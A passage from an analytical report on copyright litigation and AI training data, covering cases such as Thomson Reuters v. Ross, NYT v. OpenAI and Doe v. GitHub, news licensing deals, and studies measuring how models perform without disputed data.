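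The decision is narrower than the general rule Mills draws from it, that training isn't fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. Montgomery-Reeves relied on Ross's aim to compete directly with Westlaw and on its "highly similar purpose". According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), she called the use "minimally transformative at best". Under the New York approach, lost licensing fees count when a use is minimally transformative.

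### What the ruling means for generative AI

Ross's tool could only return existing text, and the court stressed that it could not generate original expression. A developer of a general-purpose model will say that its product writes poems, code and business letters and isn't a substitute for any one source. The ruling also binds federal trial courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, so Judge Stein in Manhattan doesn't have to follow it.

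Rights-holders will reply that the reasoning about emerging markets doesn't depend on what the tool produces. Their trade group, the Copyright Alliance, reached that conclusion in Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. The argument is strongest against a product that does the same job as its source, such as a chatbot that tells a reader the morning's news.

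Critics have also attacked the ruling that headnotes can be copyrighted. Under the merger doctrine, copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea, because protecting the words would then protect the idea. Bibas thought there were many ways to state a point of law. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got merger wrong. If the critics are right, the ruling could give companies control over some of the simplest ways to state the law.

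### What the lawsuit cost Ross

Thomson Reuters sued Ross in May 2020. Ross closed on 31 January 2021 because of mounting legal costs, according to AI CERTs (2026). Its founders also said at the time that the suit had made it impossible to raise new money. Bibas first ruled on fair use 32 months after the company closed.

That first ruling, in September 2023, would have sent the question to a jury. Bibas postponed the trial two days before it was due to start (Stevens & Lee, *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*) and then reversed himself on nearly every issue. If an experienced judge could change his mind this much about the same facts, Ross had no reliable way to predict the result when it commissioned the memos.

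The damages were also uncertain. If a court treated Westlaw as a single compilation, the maximum statutory award would be $150,000, far less than the cost of defending the case. If it counted the 2,243 headnotes separately, the award could range from $1.7 million to $336 million. The dispute over which headnotes were still in copyright was unresolved when the appeal began. The cost of the defence, c in the earlier formula, was more than Ross could afford, so its chance of winning hardly mattered.

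Ross had countered with an antitrust claim and a defence of copyright misuse, which is also the defence that Suno and Udio now raise against the record labels. Bibas rejected both. Thomson Reuters bought Casetext, a start-up with an AI assistant for lawyers, for $650 million in 2023. The suit had eliminated one supplier of AI legal research and perhaps deterred others.

### The New York Times against OpenAI

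The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, after months of licensing talks failed. By May 2026 the case had more than 1,300 docket entries, far more litigation than Ross could have afforded. The Times said in its complaint that its website was the largest proprietary source in a filtered sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used to train language models. The complaint included 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing Times articles nearly word for word. OpenAI replied that the Times had manipulated the model to get them, and called such copying a rare bug.

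The case has burdened OpenAI even without a ruling on fair use. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order lasted until September. The court later required OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations so that the plaintiffs could search them for copied articles.

Stein has yet to rule on the companies' requests to find the training lawful without a trial, which the news organisations opposed in October. According to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*, the Justice Department argued that using copyrighted texts to train generative models shouldn't expose developers to broad liability. On 30 October OpenAI published extracts from 20 supporting briefs, including some by librarians, law professors and the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, and accused the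 Times of seeking "an undeserved payday". Rijo points out that OpenAI left out the briefs on the other side.

Copyright protection is especially weak for news because nobody owns facts. A model that learns from the Times who won an election has taken nothing that copyright protects. Experts interviewed for Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts* said that publishers must show either that chatbots use their prose or that AI is diluting the market for human journalism. The first is probably easier for publishers to prove, since they have examples of copied text.

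### Archives and live answers

A chatbot can use news in two ways. Months before anyone uses the model, its developer can train it on an archive of millions of articles. The model learns from them but seldom reproduces any particular one. Or, when a user asks about today's events, the service can search the web, add the text of several current articles to the model's input and have it write an answer. This second method, called retrieval-augmented generation, works even if the articles weren't in the training data.

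Fetching is harder to defend as transformative than training. The publisher sells the news the reader wants, and a good enough summary makes a visit to the publisher's site unnecessary. Publishers can also see the copying in the answer, without access to the training data. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, filed a brief supporting neither side in the OpenAI case. Rijo reports its view that training was probably fair use, but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't.

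A 2018 ruling helps publishers here. TVEyes recorded television broadcasts and let clients search them and watch clips. The federal appeals court in New York ruled for Fox News, which had challenged the service that played the clips but not the searchable index. TVEyes's success in selling clips showed that Fox could have earned money from that market. Stein has to follow that decision, as do the other judges in his court who are hearing suits about live answers.

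Two News Corp companies, Dow Jones and the New York Post, sued the AI search company Perplexity in October 2024. They alleged that it copied their articles into an index and used them to write answers that replaced the originals. In August 2025 a Manhattan judge refused to dismiss or transfer the case. The Times and the Chicago Tribune also sued Perplexity that December. More than a dozen publishers sued the AI company Cohere, and in November 2025 another judge let them pursue a claim that its summaries infringed their copyrights.

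Three Japanese newspapers, Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi, sued Perplexity in Tokyo in August 2025, each claiming about 2.2 billion yen (roughly $15 million). Japanese law is unusually permissive about AI training, which may explain why the papers sued a company that answers questions from live articles.

Publishers can also try to block a fetcher by putting articles behind a paywall or telling crawlers to stay away, and then sue if the developer gets round the barrier. Canadian news publishers took this approach when they sued Anthropic in October 2026. Mills reports that they allege the company scraped their sites in breach of the sites' terms and circumvented technical protections. Like the labels' claim about YouTube downloads, this allegation could survive a ruling that the training was fair.

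### What AI companies pay for news

Companies seldom publish the value of these deals, so most of the sums below come from press reports. The *Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, reported the figures for News Corp and the Times.

| Seller and buyer | Announced | What the deal covers | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, OpenAI | July 2023 | Part of the text archive | Undisclosed |
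| Axel Springer, OpenAI | December 2023 | Training, and summaries of current articles in ChatGPT | Tens of millions of euros |
| News Corp, OpenAI | May 2024 | Current and archived articles | Over $250 million in five years, partly as credits for OpenAI's services |
| New York Times, Amazon | May 2025 | Training, and summaries and excerpts in products such as Alexa | $20–25 million a year |

The Amazon deal pays the Times about as much in a year as it had spent on its AI lawsuits in two and a half years, but that is only about 1% of the Times's revenue. News Corp signed a licensing deal with OpenAI five months before its subsidiaries sued Perplexity. Suing one developer may help the company get a better price from others.

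Because most of these deals also cover access to current articles, their prices don't show what a developer would pay for training alone. The Associated Press deal is the clearest example of an archive sale, but its price is secret and the agency also got access to OpenAI's technology.

### How a deal becomes evidence

A publisher suing for infringement can cite other publishers' deals as proof that a licensing market exists, as the record labels do against Suno and Udio. The prices in those deals also give the court a starting point for calculating lost fees. The Times can now cite its own deal with Amazon against OpenAI. *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone* (Kupferschmid, 2026), by the Copyright Alliance's chief executive, argues more broadly that licensing supports AI innovation.

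US evidence rules generally bar parties from using settlements to prove that a disputed claim is valid or how much it is worth, though courts disagree on whether this covers settlements of other disputes. Licences signed without a lawsuit avoid this problem. Plaintiffs still cite settlements, and Mills says the payment per book in the Anthropic case already appears in other filings as a benchmark for damages.

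The developer will answer that it paid for fresh articles, reliable access or freedom from lawsuits, and that this does not prove it must pay for training. This is partly true. In 2007 the law professor James Gibson described the underlying problem as doctrinal feedback, in which companies afraid of being sued buy licences they may not need, courts treat the licences as proof of a market, and the law then expands to require licences from everyone.

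The effect on a developer's risk could be large. The publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft claim rights in 10.8 million works. If each work qualified for the ordinary minimum award of $750, damages would total $8.1 billion. Each extra percentage point in the chance of losing would then add $81 million to the expected loss, more than News Corp's deal costs OpenAI in a year. The defendants would dispute the count, since newspapers often register many articles together and a compilation earns only one award. Even so, a developer has reason to describe its next deal as payment for access and to avoid one that covers only training.

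### What publishers changed

The best evidence that publishers affected a capability is that OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's web browsing in July 2023. It did so because users who asked for a page's full text sometimes got it, including text from behind paywalls. The company said it wanted to do right by content owners. Browsing returned in late September, with a way for websites to block it. OpenAI was then negotiating with the Times, which hadn't yet sued. The threat of a lawsuit and the company's wish to sign up publishers may both have contributed.

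Perplexity announced in July 2024 that it planned to share advertising revenue with publishers, weeks after *Forbes* accused it of copying an investigation. Perplexity said it had been working on the plan before the complaints. Publishers in the scheme get a share of the revenue when Perplexity uses their articles, and users get much the same answers as before.

Publishers have less influence when they need the developer more than it needs them. Google places AI-written summaries above its search results. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, sued over them in September 2025, alleging that a publisher can't keep its articles out of the summaries without also harming its place in search. Most news sites depend on readers from Google too much to give them up, so they have little leverage over Google except a lawsuit.

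Publishers have changed the terms on which developers access live articles more than the models themselves. Developers pay some publishers, link to their articles and let sites block certain crawlers, but no major developer is known to have withdrawn a model because it was trained on news. However, Ross, a small company whose rival owned the material and refused to license it, lost its whole product. A ruling by Judge Stein against training would give news publishers a claim over the models too. For now, their strongest claims concern articles that developers haven't fetched yet, which publishers can still withhold or sell.

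## Code: a leading capability with weak rights-holders

Most of the programmers whose code trained AI models had already put it online for others to reuse under a few conditions, whereas news publishers can still withhold future articles. These programmers number in the millions, rarely register their copyrights, and have no trade group like the record labels' to sue for them. Writing software has also become one of the things AI models do best. If the power to sue shapes what AI developers build, code should show what happens when that power is missing, although the models' skill at coding may be unrelated to programmers' weak legal position.

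### The suit against Copilot

GitHub, which Microsoft bought in 2018, is the largest host of open-source software, programs whose authors publish the source code. In 2021 GitHub and OpenAI introduced Copilot, which drafts code as a programmer types. Its model was trained on billions of lines of public code, much of it under licences that require copies to keep the author's name and copyright notice.

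Two anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI on 3 November 2022, alleging that Copilot reproduced licensed code without the required notices. One of their lawyers, Butterick, wrote in *We've filed a lawsuit challenging GitHub Copilot* (2022) that the proposed class covered "possibly millions" of GitHub users. He later represented the illustrators suing Midjourney.

The complaint listed eleven kinds of claim, including fraud, unfair competition and conspiracy, but not copyright infringement. A US owner must register a work before suing for infringement, but few programmers register their code, and the companies would have pleaded fair use. The lawyers relied mainly on section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits removing "copyright management information", such as an author's name, a copyright notice or licence terms. Courts generally don't require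 registration for this claim, and they can award $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. Programmers could therefore seek damages similar to the statutory damages for infringement that they had lost by not registering.

The plaintiffs estimated these damages at more than $9 billion. *Class action against GitHub Copilot* (Corbet, 2022) quotes the calculation, which multiplies the $2,500 minimum by three violations per user and 1.2 million users. This assumes that every user received unlawful output at least once, which nobody had shown. Corbet also doubted that some of the copied code deserved protection. One of the complaint's main examples was a short function that checks whether a number is even.

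Some programmers did not want financial compensation. The Software Freedom Conservancy, which enforces open-source licences, said that enforcement should aim for compliance rather than financial gain. AI developers have less to fear from rights-holders whose own advocates disapprove of large damages.

### Most of the claims fail

Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of the claims in May 2023, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. He also ruled that the programmers could not seek damages, because they hadn't identified any case of Copilot reproducing their own code. They then produced examples by typing parts of their files into Copilot and letting it continue. The companies called this a manufactured injury and said no real user would write such prompts. In January 2024, Tigar nevertheless let three of the five plaintiffs seek damages.

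The same ruling, the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), removed most of what was left of the case. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that protect the same rights, and Tigar found that the negligence and unjust enrichment claims did so. The programmers therefore lost several claims for being too similar to copyright infringement, which they had avoided suing for.

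He also dismissed the section 1202 claims, because Copilot's output was not identical to the programmers' code. Two contract claims survived, one for breach of the open-source licences and one alleging that GitHub had sold licensed code. The companies had not asked him to dismiss either. The licence claim is central to the programmers' complaint, but it gives them little leverage, because contract damages normally compensate for a loss and someone who gave their code away will struggle to prove one.

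### Must the copy be identical?

Suppose a programmer publishes a file with her name at the top. Copying the file without the name removes it, but studying the file and writing a similar one doesn't, because the new file never carried her name. Copilot's output ranges from nearly word-for-word copies to code that does the same job in different words.

Tigar ruled that the programmers' DMCA claim required identical copies. Their complaint hurt them on this point because it said that Copilot produced modified versions more often than verbatim ones. He allowed an early appeal on the question, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, agreed in December 2024 to hear it. According to Mealey's *Coders Push Back On DMCA Identicality Ruling In AI Case* (2025), the programmers argued that the law doesn't require identical copies and that, even if it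 did, the companies had used exact copies in training.

Richer rights-holders took the programmers' side. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github* lists a joint brief from the Authors Guild, the Association of American Publishers and the News/Media Alliance. EFF backed the companies, warning that the programmers' reading would create a general right to be credited, with consequences well beyond AI. At the hearing in February 2026, OpenAI's lawyer said removal of copyright management information (CMI) happens when a defendant "tampers with existing CMI on existing works" (Courthouse News' *AI companies urge Ninth Circuit to make copyright decisions clear*).

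The court ruled for the companies in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* on 16 September 2026. Circuit Judge Miller (2026) accepted that the programmers faced a substantial enough risk of harm to sue, but held that Copilot's outputs are "new works that never contained that information", so nothing had been removed from them. An owner must allege facts showing that someone removed or altered the notice on an existing work. It isn't enough to allege that a similar work lacks the notice.

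This rule depends more on what happened to the notice than on how exact the copy is. CCIA, a trade group that supported the companies, concedes in *Doe v. Github* (2026) that a close resemblance can still be circumstantial evidence that a notice was removed. The court declined to consider whether the companies had stripped notices from the code while preparing it for training because the programmers had forfeited that argument, but another plaintiff could still raise it.

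The programmers' defeat may hurt owners with far more money. Music publishers suing Anthropic over song lyrics have also brought a section 1202 claim, and Anthropic cited the ruling against the programmers the day after it was issued, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). Small owners can benefit from cases that large owners win, as Tony Justice did from the labels' case against Suno, but a case that small owners lose can also set a precedent that binds large ones. The ruling doesn't affect the publishers' separate infringement claim over 499 lyrics.

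### Why the large software companies stayed out

Large software companies have the money, lawyers and registrations that individual programmers lack, and some are very willing to sue. Oracle, for example, fought several rounds of litigation against Rimini Street, which provides support for Oracle's products. In one round, a trial judge held that Rimini's software infringed because it worked only with Oracle's. Fenwick's *Interoperable or Infringing* reports that the Ninth Circuit unanimously threw out that part of the ruling.

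No large software company is known to have sued an AI developer for training on its code. These companies keep the code they most want to protect on private servers, where crawlers can't reach it, and guard it as a trade secret. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that businesses using AI to write software now rely more on secrecy, because copyright may not protect what the AI writes. The code that large software companies publish is often meant to be copied. Meta and Google, for example, give away programming tools under permissive licences so that other companies will adopt them.

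Many of these companies also gain from AI coding tools. Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell them, and most others buy them for their own engineers. A company that persuaded a court to outlaw training on public code would damage a product it sells or uses. Record labels had no comparable stake in AI music generators when they sued Suno and Udio.

The law also gave rights-holders in code little encouragement. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court considered Google's copying of about 11,500 lines from Java, a programming language that Oracle had acquired. The lines named and organised ready-made functions, and Google copied them so that programmers who knew Java could easily write apps for its Android phones. Google wrote its own code to carry out those functions. Oracle sued in 2010 and sought around $9 billion. The court ruled six to two that the copying was fair use, assuming without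 deciding that copyright covered the lines.

The majority in Google v. Oracle reasoned that declaring code is further from the core of copyright than most programs, because it is bound up with uncopyrightable ideas and with the effort programmers have put into learning it. An AI developer can use this reasoning to argue that code in general deserves weaker protection than a novel. The precedent doesn't settle the matter, since Copilot's developers copied whole programs, while Google took only what it needed for compatibility. For a similar reason, Judge Bibas declined in the Ross case to extend earlier software rulings to legal headnotes. Still, a software company considering a lawsuit knew that Oracle had spent eleven years on a case and lost.

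### What developers changed

Developers of coding tools did respond to legal risk, though mostly without changing what the tools could do.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2022 | GitHub offers a filter that blocks Copilot suggestions matching public code |
| June 2022 | Amazon previews CodeWhisperer, which flags suggestions resembling its training code and names the licence |
| October 2022 | BigCode, a research project led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, releases The Stack, a dataset of permissively licensed code that authors can ask to leave |
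| August 2023 | GitHub begins testing a feature that links matching suggestions to the original projects and their licences |
| September 2023 | Microsoft promises to defend business customers sued over Copilot's output, and to pay any judgment, if they used its filters |

GitHub's filter checks a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters, against public code. Slightly altered copies can get through. In October 2022 Tim Davis, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, complained that Copilot had reproduced large chunks of his code even with the filter on. The filter came before the lawsuit, so the suit can't have caused it, but critics had accused Copilot of breaching licences since its launch.

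The linking feature is more interesting as evidence of steering. GitHub announced plans for it on 1 November 2022, two weeks after Butterick publicly said he was investigating Copilot and two days before he sued. The complaint asked for an order that Copilot supply licence and attribution information with its code, which the feature partly does. But GitHub had talked about tracking the origin of suggestions in 2021, so legal pressure may only have sped up a feature it already intended to build.

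Microsoft promised to indemnify its customers against legal losses, which suggests that it thought a large award was very unlikely. If it had put its chance of losing the $9 billion claim at 10%, its expected loss would have been $900 million. Copilot would have brought in $144 million a year if all 1.2 million early users had paid the launch price of $10 a month. A company that believed those odds would probably have redesigned the product or retrained its model on permissively licensed code, rather than taking on its customers' risk as well.

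BigCode left code under copyleft licences out of its training data. These licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it on the same terms. BigCode also built a tool that let programmers check whether their work was included. Its organisers presented these choices as responsible research, so fear of lawsuits may have had little to do with them. The StarCoder model, trained on this data and released in May 2023, matched or beat an early version of OpenAI's Codex in BigCode's own tests.

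### Would code have advanced anyway?

Code is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model is rewarded for success, because a computer can check in seconds whether a program passes a test. The developer gives the model a task with automatic tests. The model writes many attempts, software runs them all, and training adjusts the parameters to make the successful kinds of attempt more likely. No programmer has to grade the results or supply a correct answer. There is no comparable test of whether a chorus is good, which is why the music generator Suno collects listeners' preferences.

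Customers also pay well for code. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, reached annualised revenue of $1 billion by November 2025, six months after its general release. Suno took more than two years to pass $300 million. This gave AI developers good reason to put their best researchers and most of their computing power into software, regardless of who owned the training data.

OpenAI's original paper on Codex, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), contains evidence for both explanations. OpenAI further trained a GPT-3-type model on code from 54 million public GitHub repositories. On a test of 164 programming problems, GPT-3 solved none and Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt at each. When Codex had 100 attempts at each problem, at least one passed the tests for 70.2% of them. Free access to programmers' work produced the first gain, while the second depended on being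 able to run the attempts and keep the ones that worked.

The ability to run code became much more important once developers began using test results as training rewards. DeepSeek described such training for its R1 model in January 2025. Public code still matters because developers often build the training exercises from open-source projects, which come with their own tests and a record of past bugs and fixes. Owners with more power to sue could have made this material expensive too.

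Code had both weak rights-holders and answers that computers can check, so its success alone can't show which mattered more. Either one seems able to speed up a capability without the other. Most picture owners had as little litigation power as programmers, and image generators arrived early although no automatic test can tell a good picture from a bad one. Models have also advanced quickly in mathematics, where computers can check many answers, although much of the best teaching material belongs to publishers that sue, such as Elsevier.

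Developers are unlikely to have chosen code because its owners were weak. OpenAI became interested after noticing that GPT-3 could already write simple programs, and it was training on books and newspapers during the same period, although their owners were better able to sue. The weakness of code's owners still mattered, because Copilot's developers used public code without negotiating with anyone and could launch before they had a way to credit its authors. If code's owners had been as able to sue as the record labels, the developers would probably have had to pay them or start with permissively licensed code, as BigCode did.

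Weak rights-holders therefore made code models cheaper to build and probably brought them somewhat earlier. Strong rights-holders probably would not have prevented them, because the product was valuable enough to justify buying licences and millions of programmers had already given permission to anyone willing to credit them. The surviving contract claims could still produce better evidence if discovery reveals what GitHub's managers thought they risked when they decided to train on everything.

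## How much models lose without the disputed data

A lawsuit over training data can take away a capability only if models need that data. Code models may not need it, since StarCoder, which was trained on permissively licensed programs, did about as well as an early version of OpenAI's Codex. Researchers have made similar comparisons for text, usually by training two models in the same way on different data and giving them the same tests.

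### Sites that refuse AI crawlers

A website can publish a file called robots.txt that tells crawlers which pages they may visit. Since mid-2023, many large publishers have used it to refuse AI companies. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, 2025) measured how much performance a language model loses if its developer respects these refusals. They took FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages in English, and removed every page from sites that, in January 2025, refused at least one AI crawler on a list. This cut the collection by 8%. They call the difference in performance between models trained with and without the removed pages the data compliance gap.

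The researchers first trained two models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one from the full collection and one from the filtered version. On ten standard tests of general knowledge and common sense, the first model averaged 42.5% and the second 42.8%. Without one of the common-sense tests, the filtered model would be 0.3 points behind instead of ahead, so the gap is close to zero either way. They then trained a third model with the pages of 1,158 news publishers also removed, a further 4% of the tokens, and it averaged 42.6%. However, the filtered model did noticeably worse on facts normally set out in tables or lists, and on questions that alter facts to mislead.

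The second method needed less computation. A model that had trained only on filtered data finished its training on a mixture that put back the blocked sites from one field. Restoring news sites or maths and science sites made no consistent difference. After 1.7 trillion tokens of training in all, restoring medical sites such as WebMD, Healthline and the JAMA journals raised the score on questions drawn from biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and the score on public health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. These gains are small, though larger than the fluctuations that the other fields produced. In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens, the biomedical score didn't improve.

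The losses are so small partly because other sites republish the blocked articles. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a passage of 50 consecutive tokens with a *New York Times* article, compared with 0.267% in the filtered collection, so about three-quarters of the overlap remained.

The study measures only the effect of removing data whose owners have refused its use in training. Much of the remaining 92% is also under copyright, but its owners haven't refused. The result is therefore more relevant to the EU's opt-out rule than to a possible US ruling that training requires permission.

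A larger model might also lose more, because small models retain little of their training data. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions from *New York Times* articles. The small model trained on everything got 28.9% right and the filtered one 27.5%, while guessing would give 25%. GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model, got 89.8%. The small models had retained so little of the newspaper's reporting that removing it could hardly lower their scores. Size also made a difference for books, where Cooper and colleagues could extract 32% of Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart* from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 but only 1% from the eight-billion-parameter version.

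### Apertus

Several of the same researchers helped build Apertus, a much larger Swiss model, under the same rule. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

Collections of web pages usually apply a site's refusal to be crawled only from the day the site makes it, so a newspaper that blocked crawlers in 2024 may still supply ten years of older articles. The Apertus team looked up the January 2025 robots.txt files of up to two million sites and applied them to all its web data from 2013 to 2024. This removed about 8% of its English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. If the team couldn't reach a site's file, it kept that site's pages.

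On six tests of general language understanding, the larger Apertus averaged 67.5%. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, whose training data is undisclosed, averaged 67.3%, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B averaged 69.8%. On seven tests of factual knowledge, Apertus scored 58.9%, well behind Llama's 66.7% and Qwen's 72.5%.

The missing web pages probably don't explain all of that difference. The Swiss team devoted about 40% of its training data to languages other than English, which probably left the model with less of the knowledge these tests measure. The smaller Apertus beat Llama 3.1 8B on the same factual tests, 56.9% to 53.2%. The developers also used different training methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

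The team also changed the training procedure so that the model never learned from some of the tokens in each passage, which makes it hard to reproduce a passage word for word. The team reports that this suppressed verbatim recall even of texts the model had seen 128 times, without lowering its test scores. A developer could use this method to reduce its exposure to legal claims over the model's output while keeping the works in its training data.

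### Norwegian newspapers and novels

In late 2023, organisations of Norwegian rights-holders asked for compensation if AI developers used their members' work, and the culture ministry told the National Library to find out what the work was worth. The resulting study, *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024), was the first controlled test of how copyrighted works affect language models.

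The researchers assembled two collections with the rights-holders' consent. The base set had 40 billion words from the web, Wikipedia, government reports and older books and newspapers. The extended set had 82 billion words, including 26 billion from books and newspapers that publishers control. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on each set for the same number of steps. They also trained the base model further on nine selections of the publishers' material. In all, they trained 17 models and tested them on 28 tasks, including translation, summarising and questions about Norwegian culture. The table shows the average change from the base model.

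| Publishers' material used | Words from publishers | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the extended set) | 26.1 billion | +6.73% |
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | 20.3 billion | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 billion | +6.37% |
| Books first written in Norwegian, and newspapers | 22.4 billion | +5.51% |
| Non-fiction books | 12.4 billion | +3.22% |
| Fiction | 5.3 billion | −1.40% |

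Newspapers alone produced nearly all of the gain. Fiction lowered the average, although it made the model's writing more varied, which helped on few of the tasks. The figures may overstate the value of the publishers' material, because the models in the lower rows had about 16% more training than the base model, and the extra training may have helped regardless of the data.

The advantage also shrank under more realistic conditions. When the researchers started from Mistral 7B, which had been trained mostly on English, the gap between the base and extended versions became very small. Mistral's makers don't disclose its training data, which may already have included similar material or been so large that more text hardly mattered. Training the models on about 5,000 instructions written by research assistants narrowed the gap too.

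Fan and colleagues, by contrast, found that an English model did not need any news in its training data. Supply may explain the difference. The facts in English newspapers reappear on thousands of other sites, whereas a Norwegian developer has far fewer places to find well-edited Norwegian.

Rights-holders also influenced the project itself in a small way, without a lawsuit. After the team shared its findings, some of them demanded a new interpretation of the agreements that had allowed it to use certain newspapers in the base set. The team could not publish the base models as planned, so it removed about a billion words of newspapers and trained replacements, which performed as well as the originals.

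Other countries are collecting text that nobody can withdraw in this way. *The German Commons* (2025) presents 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German. That is a lot for one language, but only about 1% of the 15 trillion tokens that Apertus trained on, so a developer would still need much more text from other sources. Smaller languages will probably have far less openly licensed text than German.

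### Training only on text with permission

Some researchers have applied a much stricter rule than robots.txt and used only text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including scientific papers, US government documents, court decisions, Wikipedia, old books, open-source code and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. The team excluded sources whose licences it didn't trust, because people often repost copyrighted work under a licence they have no right to grant.

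It then trained two seven-billion-parameter models, called Comma, on one trillion and two trillion tokens. They performed about as well as the seven-billion-parameter versions of Meta's first two Llama models, which were trained with similar amounts of computing. Because the first Llama had trained on Books3, the result is some evidence that a developer can do without pirated books. The evidence is limited because the Llama models date from 2023 and developers had learned to train models more efficiently by 2025, so Comma may still have lost performance because of its data.

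Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, removed that complication by using the same method to train models on nine text collections, at four sizes from 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters. On the average of eleven tests, the collection behind Comma and another openly licensed one, Common Corpus, scored below every carefully filtered web collection at every size. So restricting training to openly licensed text did lower scores at this scale.

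A third permissive collection, MixtureVitae, did much better. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on it had an average score close to that of one trained on FineWeb-Edu, one of the filtered web collections. It caught up because MixtureVitae includes a lot of maths, code and worked instructions, much of it written by AI models. Nearly all of the improvement came from two tests where such material helps, and on the other nine the FineWeb-Edu model still led by 64% to 59%. The researchers conclude that licence status alone doesn't predict performance, because the mixture of material and the filtering also matter.

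### Books and literary style

Developers of models that handle long documents noticed when Books3 disappeared. In *Stacked from One*, Han, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extended the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 to read longer texts, and compared earlier methods of doing this with and without Books3 in the additional training data. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

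On passages of about 8,000 tokens, dropping Books3 raised one method's perplexity (lower is better) from 2.84 to 3.02 on scientific papers and from 6.24 to 6.40 on public-domain novels. A second method's perplexity rose more, by about 8% to 12% depending on the kind of text. Han and colleagues suspect that professionally written books contain clearer and better organised prose than most web pages. Their comparison is rough because they had to reproduce the first method's results themselves, and a rerun can differ from the original for other reasons. Oddly, dropping a collection of books also hurt the first method more on scientific papers than on novels. Their new design, trained without Books3, recovered part of the loss.

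None of these scores measures how well a model writes. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested this with human readers. Three AI models and writers trained in leading US creative writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Then 28 expert readers, themselves trained writers, and 516 college-educated general readers chose between a human and an AI passage without knowing which was which.

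When the models had only instructions and a few examples, the experts strongly preferred the human passages. General readers saw no difference in style and preferred the AI's writing. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT for 30 authors, each time giving it further training on one author's complete works. The experts now chose the AI passage about 74% of the time for closeness to the author's style and 58% for quality, while general readers chose it 80% of the time for style and 70% for quality. A leading AI detector recognised 97% of the earlier AI passages but only 3% of the new ones.

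The median cost was $81 per author, not counting the work of turning short passages into a novel. Imitations were no better for authors with more published text, so a few books are apparently enough.

This is the strongest evidence that a capability depends on particular owned works, but it has limits. The human writers were imitating someone else, which is not how they would choose to write. The study also didn't test a model fine-tuned on other authors' literary fiction, so it can't separate the effect of training on one author's books from the effect of training on good fiction of any kind. If general training on good fiction accounts for most of the improvement, a developer could license a few hundred novels and get a similar result.

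Chakrabarty and colleagues, one of whom is a copyright scholar, present their findings as evidence of market harm, the kind of evidence Judge Chhabria found missing in the case against Meta. Authors would still have to show that the training itself infringed their copyright, because copyright doesn't protect their style.

### Substitutes

Developers can also replace disputed data with material that nobody else owns, or that they make themselves.

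Text written by AI models is plentiful and cheap, and it helped MixtureVitae. Kandpal and colleagues refused to use it because courts haven't settled whether a developer may freely license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work. The record labels raise a similar objection to Suno's v6. A developer that relies heavily on synthetic text may therefore still face legal risk from the data used to train the model that wrote it.

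Developers can train models on instructions and examples that people write, or on people's choices between two outputs. The Norwegian instructions helped at modest cost, and Suno credits its users' preferences for part of v6's quality. This kind of data trains a model to use what it has already learned but adds few new facts.

Where a computer can check the answers, as in maths and coding, reinforcement learning needs hardly any copyrighted text. The Apertus team had not yet used this method and gives that as a likely reason why its models trailed others in those subjects. The lack of reinforcement learning may have hurt the models there more than the missing web pages did. But no program can check whether a paragraph sounds like Han Kang, so the method helps much less with style.

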